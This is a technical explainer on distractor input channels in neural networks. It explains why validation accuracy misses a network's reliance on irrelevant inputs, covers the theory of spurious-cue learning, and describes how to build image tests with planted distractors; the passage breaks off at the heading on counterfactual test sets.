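# Distractor input channels and model selection: what validation accuracy does not show about a network's inputs

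## What distractor channels are and what validation accuracy measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Its input often comes in separable parts, called input channels, such as the colour planes of a photograph, the spectral bands of a satellite image, the readings of several sensors, or a picture and its caption. The intended rule is the rule people want the network to use to reach its answers. A distractor channel is an input channel that the intended rule ignores.

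Suppose a task has two input channels, each a small greyscale picture. The digit channel holds a handwritten digit, which the network must classify. The picture channel holds a photograph of a piece of clothing, chosen at random and independently of the digit. Someone trains two networks on this task and tests both on 10,000 examples not used in training. Each network classifies 9,900 of the digits correctly, an accuracy of 99%.

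Network A computes ten scores, one per digit, from the digit channel alone, and answers with the highest. Network B computes the same scores but adds twice the average brightness of the picture channel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), to the score for "3". On all 10,000 images, the leading score was already at least 5 points ahead of the next, so adding at most 2 never changes the answer. The two networks therefore have the same accuracy on these images, even though only network B uses the picture channel. If a new camera then supplies the picture channel with brightness values up to 4, the addition can reach 8, and network B starts to report threes where there are none. Network A's answers are unaffected.

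*When less is more* (2022) describes a similar dataset, Side-by-Side MNIST. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a clothing picture from Fashion-MNIST in random order, and the label is always the digit. The distractor is beside the digit instead of in a separate channel, but the problem is the same.

### What the accuracy figure estimates

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual workflow. Developers randomly split their labelled examples into a training set and a validation set. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss on the training set, where loss is a measure of how wrong an answer is. The developers then use the validation set to choose everything that training does not set, such as the architecture or the strength of a penalty on large weights.

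That last step is model selection, which means choosing one trained network, checkpoint (a saved state of the weights partway through training) or setting from several candidates by a stated criterion. *Train on Validation* (2018) formally gives the standard criterion, which is to compute the average loss of each of K candidates on the validation set and take the candidate with the lowest. Often the criterion is instead the highest validation accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data.

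The selected network's validation accuracy slightly overstates its true accuracy, because the selection favoured whichever candidate was lucky on those particular examples. For this reason, *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) recommends a separate test set that is not used at any stage of learning, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that developers should use it only once. In the digit example the effect is small. A true accuracy of 99% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the luckiest of ten equally good networks would typically look better than it is by no more than about 0.15 points. A test set corrects this bias, but it does not help distinguish network A from network B, because it comes from the same distribution as the validation set.

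Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a held-out score as an estimate of a network's expected error, meaning its average error over an unlimited supply of new examples from one fixed distribution. For the estimate to be valid, they require that the evaluation data be independent of the networks being evaluated, that the examples be drawn independently from a single distribution, and that there be enough of them. Any claim beyond this estimate needs further assumptions.

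Even if all three conditions hold in the digit example, accuracy will not show the difference between the two networks, for two reasons. Accuracy depends only on whether the top answer is right, so it doesn't change when the scores shift but the top answer stays the same. It is also averaged over one distribution, which contains no pictures of brightness 4, so the networks' answers on such pictures don't affect it. Ten million more validation images would shrink the standard error, but the two networks would still be tied.

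### Reliance and usefulness

The two networks differ in reliance, which is how much a trained network's output changes when one channel is changed and the rest of the input is held fixed. If the network is a function f and its input is (r, d), where r is the relevant channel and d is the distractor, then reliance on the distractor is how much f(r, d) differs from f(r, d′) for the same r. This comparison is an intervention because it sets the distractor to a new value, whether or not the resulting combination would occur on its own.

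Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define zero reliance. A function f does not depend on d if some function g of r alone satisfies f(r, d) = g(r) for every possible input. Otherwise, the largest gap between f(r, d) and f(r, d′) measures the dependence. This definition depends on the range of permitted values but not on the data distribution. For example, network B's score for "3" can move by 2 points if brightness stays between 0 and 1, and by 8 if it can reach 4. A figure for reliance therefore means little without knowing which replacement values it covers.

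A channel's usefulness is a property of the data, not of any particular trained network. Raskutti and colleagues express it as the lowest expected loss that any function in a given class can reach without the channel, minus the lowest that any can reach with it. The picture channel has zero usefulness for naming digits, yet network B relies on it. A network can also fail to use valuable information that a channel holds.

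People are most likely to confuse a dispensable channel with an unused one when they retrain. A developer who removes the picture channel, retrains and gets 99% again has learned that the channel is dispensable, but not whether network B relies on it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) explain in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that this comparison involves two different models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. Their measure, model reliance, keeps the model fixed. It is the expected loss after the channel's values are swapped with those from other examples, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the swap doubles the loss. But a value of 1 can be misleading if the loss counts only wrong answers. Network B then gets exactly 1 on the validation data, because swapping one ordinary picture for another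 never changes its answer.

The right quantity to measure depends on the question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who need to know why a particular model turned them down, with biologists, who use a model to try to learn which genes matter. For questions about the model, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for setting a feature's value by intervention rather than conditioning on having observed it. When channels are correlated, observing d also tells us something about r, so conditioning can make a channel that the function ignores seem to affect the output. Choosing between trained networks is a question about the model, so the quantity to measure is reliance.

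### Four kinds of distractor

Whether validation accuracy shows that a network uses a distractor depends on how the distractor relates to the label and to the relevant channel.

An **independent distractor** carries no information about either, like the random clothing pictures. Using it can leave validation accuracy unchanged or lower it, but cannot raise it above what the best use of the relevant channel alone would give, except by luck in a finite sample. For any fixed picture, the network is a rule for reading digits. Because the pictures are random, the network's expected accuracy is the average of these rules' accuracies, which cannot exceed the accuracy of the best rule. Network B's accuracy is unchanged by the distractor. If it had added 20 times the brightness, wrong threes would have appeared in the validation results and its accuracy would have fallen.

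A distractor channel must be independent of the relevant channel and the label jointly, not just of each separately. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard warning example, in which the label is 1 exactly when two fair coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the label, and neither predicts the other, but together they determine it. A channel like either toss is not a distractor, because every correct rule needs it.

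A **spuriously correlated distractor** predicts the label in the training and validation data but may not do so in use. Suppose a network must tell two digits apart, the handwriting is so bad that the digit channel gives the right answer 80% of the time, and in 90% of the examples a shoe accompanies one digit and a shirt the other. A network that uses only the digit gets 80% on validation data, and one that uses only the clothing gets 90%, so model selection by validation accuracy will pick the second. If the clothing is random in use, the second network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the first network's stays at 80%. Using a spurious cue therefore raises validation accuracy when the relevant channel is ambiguous. If the handwriting is perfectly clear, a network that gives the clothing slight weight only ties with one that ignores it, and a network that uses the clothing instead of the digit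 does worse.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate network on that data would have to use the ink. In deployment, the network is supposed to help form that judgement, so the ink would not be there yet.

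A **redundant distractor** repeats information that the relevant channel already contains. Raskutti and colleagues use the simplest version, in which two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the label equals their shared value. The function wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ is then always correct for any weight w, and this includes ½x₁ + ½x₂ and x₁ alone. These functions give the same output on every example that the distribution can produce, so no amount of validation data can distinguish them. They differ only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ are not equal. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, for example, the equal-weight function gives 1, while x₁ alone gives 2.

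Using an exact copy thus leaves validation accuracy unchanged. A noisy copy can lower it slightly. Ewald and colleagues consider a label equal to x₁ and a distractor equal to x₁ plus some noise; a function that weights the two equally carries half the noise into its answer, for a mean squared error of a quarter of the noise variance. In a classification task an error of that size may never change an answer. (Two sensors that each measure the same thing with their own separate noise are a different matter. Averaging them raises accuracy, because each holds something that the other lacks.)

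A **suppressor** carries no information about the label by itself but helps cancel noise in the relevant channel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is interference. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, even though x₂ alone contains no information about s. Using a suppressor raises validation accuracy, sometimes by a lot. If s is +1 or −1 with equal chance and d follows a standard normal distribution, a model can predict s correctly about 84% of the time from x₁ alone and every time from both channels.

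Suppressors occur in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to correct for it. Lighting can also be a suppressor in photographs. The paper also notes that when cancellation is exact, a real-world change to the suppressor doesn't affect the model's output, because the change enters both channels and cancels. But changing the input x₂ while holding x₁ fixed moves the output by the full amount. By the definition of reliance used here, the model relies heavily on x₂, and many people would want it to. Whether such a channel counts as a distractor depends on what we decide the intended rule is.

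### Underspecification, and when reliance matters

When validation accuracy is the same whether or not a network uses a distractor, something else determines which network is chosen. D'Amour and colleagues call a machine-learning pipeline, meaning the whole procedure from data to trained network, underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected loss on the training distribution. The definition holds the architecture and training data constant, but the predictors may differ because of something as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The weight w in the redundant case is one such free unknown.

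D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which high accuracy on the training distribution conflicts with good behaviour in use. The clothing cue with bad handwriting is a structural failure: the network with the best validation score is the wrong one to choose, and training again with a new seed should reproduce the defect. In underspecification, networks from the same pipeline with the same validation accuracy behave differently from one another once conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues found this in stress tests of several deep-learning systems. Independent and redundant distractors are cases of underspecification, and so are spurious cues when the relevant channel already determines the label. Anyone choosing a network in these cases may already have a good one among the candidates, but validation accuracy cannot identify it.

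Teney and colleagues conclude that, without added assumptions, accuracy on the training distribution does not reliably select for performance elsewhere, and they note that some earlier work had suggested otherwise. Ties are also common. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, which leaves very little room to rank models by accuracy. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a separate source of uncertainty in medical imaging, and uses simulations to show that this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

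Relying on a distractor is not always a fault. If the channels and the label have the same joint distribution in use as in validation, the validation accuracy already includes any harm the distractor does on average. Even if that distribution changes, a small reliance can be harmless. If altering the distractor moves each score by at most δ, and the leading score is more than 2δ ahead of the next, the answer cannot change. Applying this test requires knowing δ for the distractor values that will occur in use, and the owner of network B did not know it.

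Reliance on a distractor matters when its values or its links to the other channels may shift, when someone else can set the channel, or when a requirement concerns how the output depends on the inputs, such as a rule that a person's race must not affect a decision. It also matters when equipment can fail. In the suppressor example, suppose the sensor for x₂ breaks and returns unrelated noise of the same size as before. The accuracy of the network that subtracts x₂ drops from 100% to about 76%, below the 84% of a network that never used the channel.

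## Why a converged network can keep using a distractor without losing accuracy

Network B matched network A's accuracy because no digit in the validation set was ambiguous enough for the brightness to change the prediction. In most real cases the distractor lowers accuracy slightly, perhaps by too little for anyone to notice. A small example with Gaussian noise gives exact numbers.

### A distractor that costs seven images in 10,000

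The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The relevant channel is x₁ = 3y + e, where e is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The distractor x₂ has the same distribution as e and is independent of y and e. A classifier outputs the sign of x₁ + a·x₂, where a is the distractor's weight relative to the relevant channel's.

The answer is correct when the margin, y(x₁ + a·x₂), is positive. Multiplying out gives 3 + y·e + a·y·x₂, because y² = 1. Flipping the sign of symmetric noise does not change its distribution, so the margin is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1 + a². Hence

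accuracy = Φ(3/√(1 + a²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. A network with a = 0 gets 99.87%, and one with a = 0.3 gets 99.80%. Before rounding, the gap is 0.068 percentage points, or about seven images in 10,000. At a = 0.1 the cost is less than one image in 10,000.

The distractor can also be a whole image. If it has 784 independent pixels, the same number of pixels as an MNIST digit, the formula still holds when a² is the sum of the squared pixel weights. A weight of about 0.011 on each pixel then gives a = 0.3, so no single weight has to look suspicious.

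Testing the two networks on different sets of 10,000 images would not reliably detect a gap of 0.068 points. The standard error of an accuracy q measured on n images is √(q(1 − q)/n), which gives 0.037 points for the first network and 0.045 for the second. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.037² + 0.045²) = 0.058 points, almost as large as the gap. The network that uses the distractor would score at least as high as the other about one time in seven.

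Testing both networks on the same images reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by twice the scores' covariance (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). In the Gaussian example, out of 10,000 images, both networks get about ten wrong, only the second gets another ten wrong, and only the first gets three wrong. The ten shared mistakes lower both scores equally and cancel, so the comparison depends on about 13 images. The standard error of the difference is √13.3 images, or 0.036 percentage points, and the chance that the second network ties or wins drops to about 4%.

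Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares pairing, in which two models answer the same questions, to giving two students the same exam. A ten-point lead means more if both students sat the same exam, because neither can have had easier questions. Wang calculates that pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8 for two language models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in the HumanEval programming test.

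Even with pairing, our gap is just under two standard errors, so the usual 5% significance test would miss it more than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 23,000 images if both networks were tested on the same ones, or 57,000 per network if they were tested on different ones. Few people choosing between networks at 99.8% accuracy would test on that many.

Differences between real training runs are mostly noise of this kind. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The networks that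 scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the variance in the networks' true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in their test scores.

Training for longer doesn't remove the variation in accuracy between seeds. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) followed 500 seeds on the same data and found that the spread stopped shrinking once the networks had converged. A half-point gap in accuracy could come from the seed alone. But Jordan found large, real differences between runs when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. The seed with the best validation score is therefore mostly lucky, and the score may not show real differences that matter in use.

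Suppose, in our example, that a replacement sensor reports the distractor in different units, making x₂ ten times as large. The standard deviation of the term 0.3·x₂ rises from 0.3 to 3, and the second network's accuracy falls to Φ(3/√10), about 82.9%. The first network's accuracy stays at 99.87%, so the gap between the two grows from 7 images in 10,000 to about 1,700.

### What training and validation leave undecided

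Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. In the Gaussian example, 0.3·x₂ exceeds 0.6 in magnitude only about 5% of the time, and x₁ lies within 0.6 of zero in only about 0.8% of examples. So on almost every validation image, the second network uses the distractor but gives the same answer it would have given without it.

The training loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it depends on the size of the margin. For two classes, the usual loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m. Training corrects the weights using the gradient of this loss, whose size with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 5 this is 0.7% of its maximum, and at a margin of 10 it is 0.005%. Once a network classifies the training examples with large margins, further training corrects its weights very little, including a distractor weight that does no harm on those examples.

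When a distractor is spuriously correlated with the label, the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data. For example, the distractor might agree with the label in 99% of the examples in both sets (the majority group) and disagree in the other 1% (the minority group). A network that gets a quarter of the minority group wrong because of the distractor would lose only 0.25 percentage points of validation accuracy, and it may gain that back if the distractor helps it classify difficult images in the majority group.

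When two input channels are redundant, the starting weights determine how much the network relies on each. In the earlier linear model with two identical inputs, the weights only need to add up to 1. Gradient descent updates each weight in proportion to the error times its input, so equal inputs give both weights the same update at every step. The difference between the weights therefore never changes, whatever the order of the examples. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. The difference between the first-layer weights on two copied channels in a deep network also stays fixed, but how much it matters depends on the later layers, which are affected by the order of training. If one copy is noisy, the order also affects the first-layer weights directly.

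The starting weights matter even more for a channel that never varies in training, such as a spare camera input that is always black. An input of zero produces a gradient of zero for its weights, so they keep their random initial values. (A channel stuck at some other constant does produce gradients, but its weights then act only as a fixed offset, and nothing teaches the network how to respond when the channel changes.)

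Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate how sensitive this leaves the network. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons, each outputting zero unless its input is positive, and training changes only the first layer. If ℓ of the d input directions never vary in the training data, and k neurons are active on a given input, the gradient of the output in the unvarying directions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. For two channels of equal size, one of them always black, with half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.35, and further training does not remove this sensitivity. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when enough directions are unvarying relative to the number of neurons, a fairly small change in those directions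 can reverse the network's answer, and the same change works on many inputs.

Ordinary image data come close to this condition even without a dead channel. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. In MNIST, 153 of 784 directions do. The theorem requires directions with no variation, so it does not apply exactly to these datasets, but it suggests that weights in most directions receive a weak signal.

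### Using the distractor can need smaller weights

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, set out to explain why training would favour a spurious cue even when the relevant channel is perfectly clear, which nothing above explains. They consider only tasks that should be easy, in which the relevant features determine the label completely and have the same distribution in training and in use. The distractor is independent of those features given the label, takes only two values in training, and has its own input coordinate, so it never mixes with them. For linear classifiers, they identify two reasons why training still puts weight on the distractor, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

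Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on linearly separable data tends towards this solution, up to scale.

Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that uses only the relevant features and classifies all the training data with a margin of at least 1. Let w_min be the shortest one that does this for the minority group alone. Write ρ for the ratio of their lengths, ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. If the distractor takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_d in the max-margin classifier satisfies

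1 − 2√ρ ≤ w_d ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

This short form of the theorem omits correction terms that are small when w_all is long. When the minority group is much easier to fit than the whole dataset, ρ is near 0 and w_d must be close to 1 or above it. Reversing the distractor on an example changes its margin by 2w_d, so at w_d = 1 an example with a margin of 1 goes to −1 and the classifier gets it wrong. When the two groups are equally hard to fit, ρ is near 1 and the upper bound pushes w_d towards 0.

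The minority group is easier to fit because it is smaller and so contains fewer difficult examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the weight norm needed to fit the relevant features grows with the number of examples. They take this as given without proving it.

A small example shows how using a distractor can shorten the weight vector without reducing the minimum margin. Suppose the one relevant feature equals 3y in easy examples and y in hard ones, where y = ±1 is the label. The distractor equals y in the majority group and −y in the minority group, which is so small that it contains only easy examples. A classifier that uses the relevant feature alone needs a weight of 1 to give the hard examples a margin of 1. With a weight of ½ on each input, a hard majority example has a margin of ½ + ½ = 1 and an easy minority example has a margin of 3/2 − ½ = 1, so every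 margin is still at least 1. The length of the weight vector falls from 1 to about 0.71, the shortest possible under that constraint. The max-margin classifier therefore weights the distractor as heavily as the relevant feature.

Both classifiers label every training example correctly. They differ on hard examples with a mismatched distractor, where the second classifier has a margin of ½ − ½ = 0 and so favors neither class. Such examples are rare in validation data too. If 5% of examples are hard and, independently, 1% have a mismatched distractor, about five in 10,000 will be both.

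Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on image data and on a table of people's habits and measurements, where the task was to tell lower from higher levels of obesity. In the original data, a yes-or-no feature for using public transport had almost no connection with the label. The max-margin classifier gave that feature 0.8% of the length of its weight vector and classified the whole test set correctly. They then drew a biased training set in which the feature matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The feature's share rose to 12%. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where the feature matched the label and 57.2% where it did not. On a validation set with the same 581-to-10 mix, overall accuracy would be about 98.8%, which would raise little concern.

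A distractor made of many parts can have the same effect even if each part only weakly predicts the label. If a channel has 784 pixels and each independently agrees with the label 75% of the time, their sum will almost certainly separate a training set of 10,000 examples. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier then puts weight on the channel that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If a single relevant feature equals the label exactly, the length of the weight vector on these pixels is at least seven times the weight on that feature.

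### Early weight that training is slow to outgrow

To isolate the other cause, Nagarajan and colleagues use a dataset with four distinct points. The relevant feature is always y. The distractor is y with probability p (the majority group) and −y otherwise (the minority group). The two groups are equally hard to fit, so there is no geometric skew. A margin of 1 requires w_r + w_d ≥ 1 for the majority and w_r − w_d ≥ 1 for the minority, where w_r and w_d are the weights on the relevant feature and the distractor. For any p below 1, the shortest solution is w_r = 1 and w_d = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the distractor.

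Gradient descent converges toward that classifier, but very slowly. At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first update is proportional to the average of y times the input. That average is 1 for the relevant feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the distractor. With p = 0.9, the distractor's first update is 80% as large as the relevant feature's. The network puts this weight on the distractor while gradients are large, and corrects it slowly because the gradients later become tiny.

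For the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins, the equations have an exact solution. Starting from zero weights and taking infinitely small steps,

w_r + w_d = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_r − w_d = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Here t is training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that w_d rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never falls. The ratio w_d/w_r falls only because the relevant weight, w_r, grows without limit. With p = 0.9 the values are as follows.

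| Training time t | Loss | Relevant weight w_r | Distractor weight w_d | Ratio w_d/w_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Training and validation accuracy are both 100% in every row because w_r is always larger than w_d. By t = 10,000 the loss is 0.0001, and the network has converged by any ordinary standard. But if the distractor is then ten times its training size and has the opposite sign to the label, it contributes −11.0 while the relevant feature contributes +8.7, so the network's answer is wrong.

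The second theorem in Nagarajan and colleagues extends this to any of their easy tasks without geometric skew. Let R(t) be the distractor's contribution to the output divided by the relevant features' contribution, both in absolute size. Then, for large t and up to constants that do not depend on t,

ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ≤ R(t) ≤ ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5, where there is no correlation, and both grow with p. They have ln t in the denominator, so they shrink slowly as t increases. On the four-point dataset with p = 0.9, the ratio reaches 0.1 at about t = 98,000 but doesn't reach 0.05 until about t = 5.8 billion, which is 59,000 times as long. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 58 billion steps.

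### More data, longer training and weight decay

More data, more training steps or a penalty on large weights would largely remove the problem for an independent distractor that varies during training. In the Gaussian example, the best value of a is exactly 0, and a fitted network misses it only because its training sample is finite. By the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression, the typical error in a is about 0.16 with 1,000 training examples and 0.05 with 10,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. Longer training moves the network toward the optimum for its sample, but cannot correct error that comes from the sample itself.

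More data instead teaches the network to use the distractor if the distractor is spuriously correlated with the label and the relevant channel is noisy, as with the clothing cue and the bad handwriting. If x₂ in the Gaussian example is changed to y plus unit noise, the best weight becomes a = 1/3, because each channel should count in proportion to its mean divided by its variance. This weight raises accuracy from 99.87% to 99.92%, and extra data brings the network closer to it instead of to 0. If the correlation reverses in use, accuracy falls to 99.43%, and it would fall much further if the scale of x₂ also changed. More data also teaches the network to use suppressors more precisely.

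When the relevant channel is clear, extra data with the same mix of groups changes little. The four-point solution depends on p and t, not on the number of copies of the four points. Geometric skew may also persist as the dataset grows. If the weight norm needed to fit n examples grows like a power of n, ρ doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For √n, ρ is the square root of the minority group's share, so with a 1% minority, ρ is 0.1 and the lower bound on w_d is 0.37.

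Adding minority examples helps. At p = 0.5, the four-point solution has w_d = 0 throughout training. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling the minority group more often during training, if its members are known. This removes statistical skew but not geometric skew, because repeating an example does not change which classifier has the largest margin. For geometric skew, they propose scaling down the margins of the minority examples, which makes those examples harder to fit.

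Longer training helps slowly on the four-point dataset, but it can help more when the relevant rule is harder to learn than the distractor. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called XOR that no linear classifier can express. The third number is a distractor that agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples.

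They prove that a two-layer network learns the distractor first and exponentially fast. If the minority share shrinks quickly enough as d grows, the growing distractor weight then suppresses learning of the XOR rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even after enough training for the network to have learned XOR had the distractor been absent. Validation accuracy therefore approaches the majority share, which itself approaches 100%, even though the network relies entirely on the distractor.

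In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed and sufficiently large minority share, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The distractor weights grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR at around step 500. The distractor weights never disappeared, however, and separate sets of neurons carried the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified formula for one neuron that estimates when the XOR weight overtakes the distractor weight. Starting from an XOR weight of 0.01, it gives a training time of about 13 for a 10% minority, 59 for 1% and 400 for 0.1%. The XOR weight therefore takes longer to overtake the distractor weight when the minority is rarer, and validation accuracy has less to gain when it does.

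The learning rate matters as well as the number of steps. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that higher rates reduce the harm from spurious cues. Part of its explanation is that gradients from well-classified majority examples vanish, so the minority examples drive the updates.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as the remedy for statistical skew when nobody knows which examples belong to the minority. They note that it greatly speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. But on the four-point dataset, training with a fixed penalty of (λ/2)(w_r² + w_d²) converges to the weights that minimize the loss plus the penalty, and these do not give the max-margin classifier. For p = 0.9, the ratio w_d/w_r at that minimum is 0.27 for λ = 0.01, 0.14 for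 λ = 0.0001 and 0.09 for λ = 0.000001. A heavier penalty leaves relatively more weight on the distractor because it keeps the weights near the proportions of the first update. The ratio goes to zero only as the penalty does, and very slowly.

When one channel is an exact copy of the other, the starting weights determine how the network splits its weight between them, unless weight decay is used. Weight decay gives networks from different seeds the same split, but it makes all of them rely on the redundant channel, because the shortest weight vector that adds up to 1 is (½, ½). More data and longer training have no effect on the split.

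Weight decay works best on a channel that never varies, because fitting the data does not require that channel's weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty, or smaller starting weights, makes their network much less sensitive to changes in directions where the data do not vary. Weight decay can be slow, though. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, 37% of the starting weight remains after 100,000 steps.

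The alternative is to make the channel vary. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) shows that noise in the directions where the data doesn't vary limits the weights in those directions if there is enough data. However, convergence is slow in linear networks, and the noise can reduce accuracy. In a linear model with squared loss, for example, noise of standard deviation σ shrinks the weight at a rate of σ² per unit of training time. When σ is 0.01, shrinking the weight by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes a training time of 10,000.

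These calculations mostly concern linear or two-layer networks, and other factors may also lead deep networks to use a distractor. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a deep network on an image dataset built to have neither skew, and the network was still not fully robust to changes in the distractor. They suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn.

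## Building an image test with planted distractor channels

To find out how a deep network treats a distractor, researchers train one on images they have built themselves, because calculations for linear and two-layer networks don't settle the question. They choose which channel determines the label, so they know which channel the network should use, and they can change the other channel freely. The digit-and-clothing task is a convenient example.

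### Choosing the relevant channel and the distractor

The builder starts with the relevant channel and a labelling rule. The rule should give each relevant input exactly one label, so that a network can classify every image correctly without the distractor. Nagarajan and colleagues often use a two-class rule on MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The digits must also be legible, or the test will measure the quality of the dataset instead of the choice of network.

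*When less is more* has three recipes besides Side-by-Side MNIST: digits under uniform noise, digits blended with CIFAR-10 photographs, and CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with stripes, where the label is the direction of the stripes and the photograph is the distractor. In all three, the distractor overlaps the relevant pixels. If accuracy falls when the distractor gets stronger, the network may be using the distractor, or the distractor may just be obscuring the digit or stripes. A distractor in its own channel leaves the digit intact, so a fall in accuracy can only come from the way the network uses that channel. This design is somewhat less realistic, because backgrounds and watermarks in real photographs do overlap the object.

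The distractor's strength is the size of its values compared with the relevant channel's, or the share of the image it fills. Strength affects how easily a network picks up the distractor, so a result at one strength may not hold at another.

What the test measures depends on how the distractor correlates with the label. If the clothing is drawn at random, the test measures whether the network has learned to ignore an uninformative channel. To test for a spurious cue, the builder can pair each of the ten digits with one of the ten Fashion-MNIST garment types and show the paired garment in, say, 99% of the training images. If the distractor is identical in every training image, varying it at test time shows how the network responds to a change that was absent from training.

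A few lines drawn on an image can serve as a cue for ten classes. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a vertical line through each colour channel of CIFAR-10 images and a horizontal line through the first channel. Each of the four lines could take one of two brightness values, which gave 16 patterns. They assigned a different pattern to each of the ten classes. Half the training images had the pattern of their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. When the patterns no longer matched the classes, the accuracy of a ResNet (a common type of deep image network) fell by at least 10 points.

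### Controls and matched training

The control dataset contains the same digits without the pictures. Deleting the picture channel changes the architecture, because the first layer loses the weights applied to that channel. Filling the channel with zeros keeps the architecture and starting weights the same, but leaves those weights untrained. The blank-channel network is therefore a fair control for ordinary accuracy. In tests that change the picture, the untrained weights will make it respond haphazardly, so a network without the channel is a better baseline.

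A useful further control is a network trained with distractor pictures drawn independently of the label. Comparing it with the blank-channel network shows how much an irrelevant input hurts performance, and comparing it with a network trained on matching garments shows the added effect of the distractor's correlation with the label.

Matched networks share the architecture, the digits, the order of the examples, the number of training steps and, as far as possible, the starting weights. The builder trains one network per dataset for each of several seeds. The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds. With that spread and five independent seeds per dataset, the difference between two average accuracies has a standard error of about 0.09 points, so a 20-point fall on altered images would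 be obvious but a 0.1-point difference on ordinary ones would not. The builder would need about 18 seeds per dataset for 0.1 points to equal two standard errors.

### Counterfactual test sets

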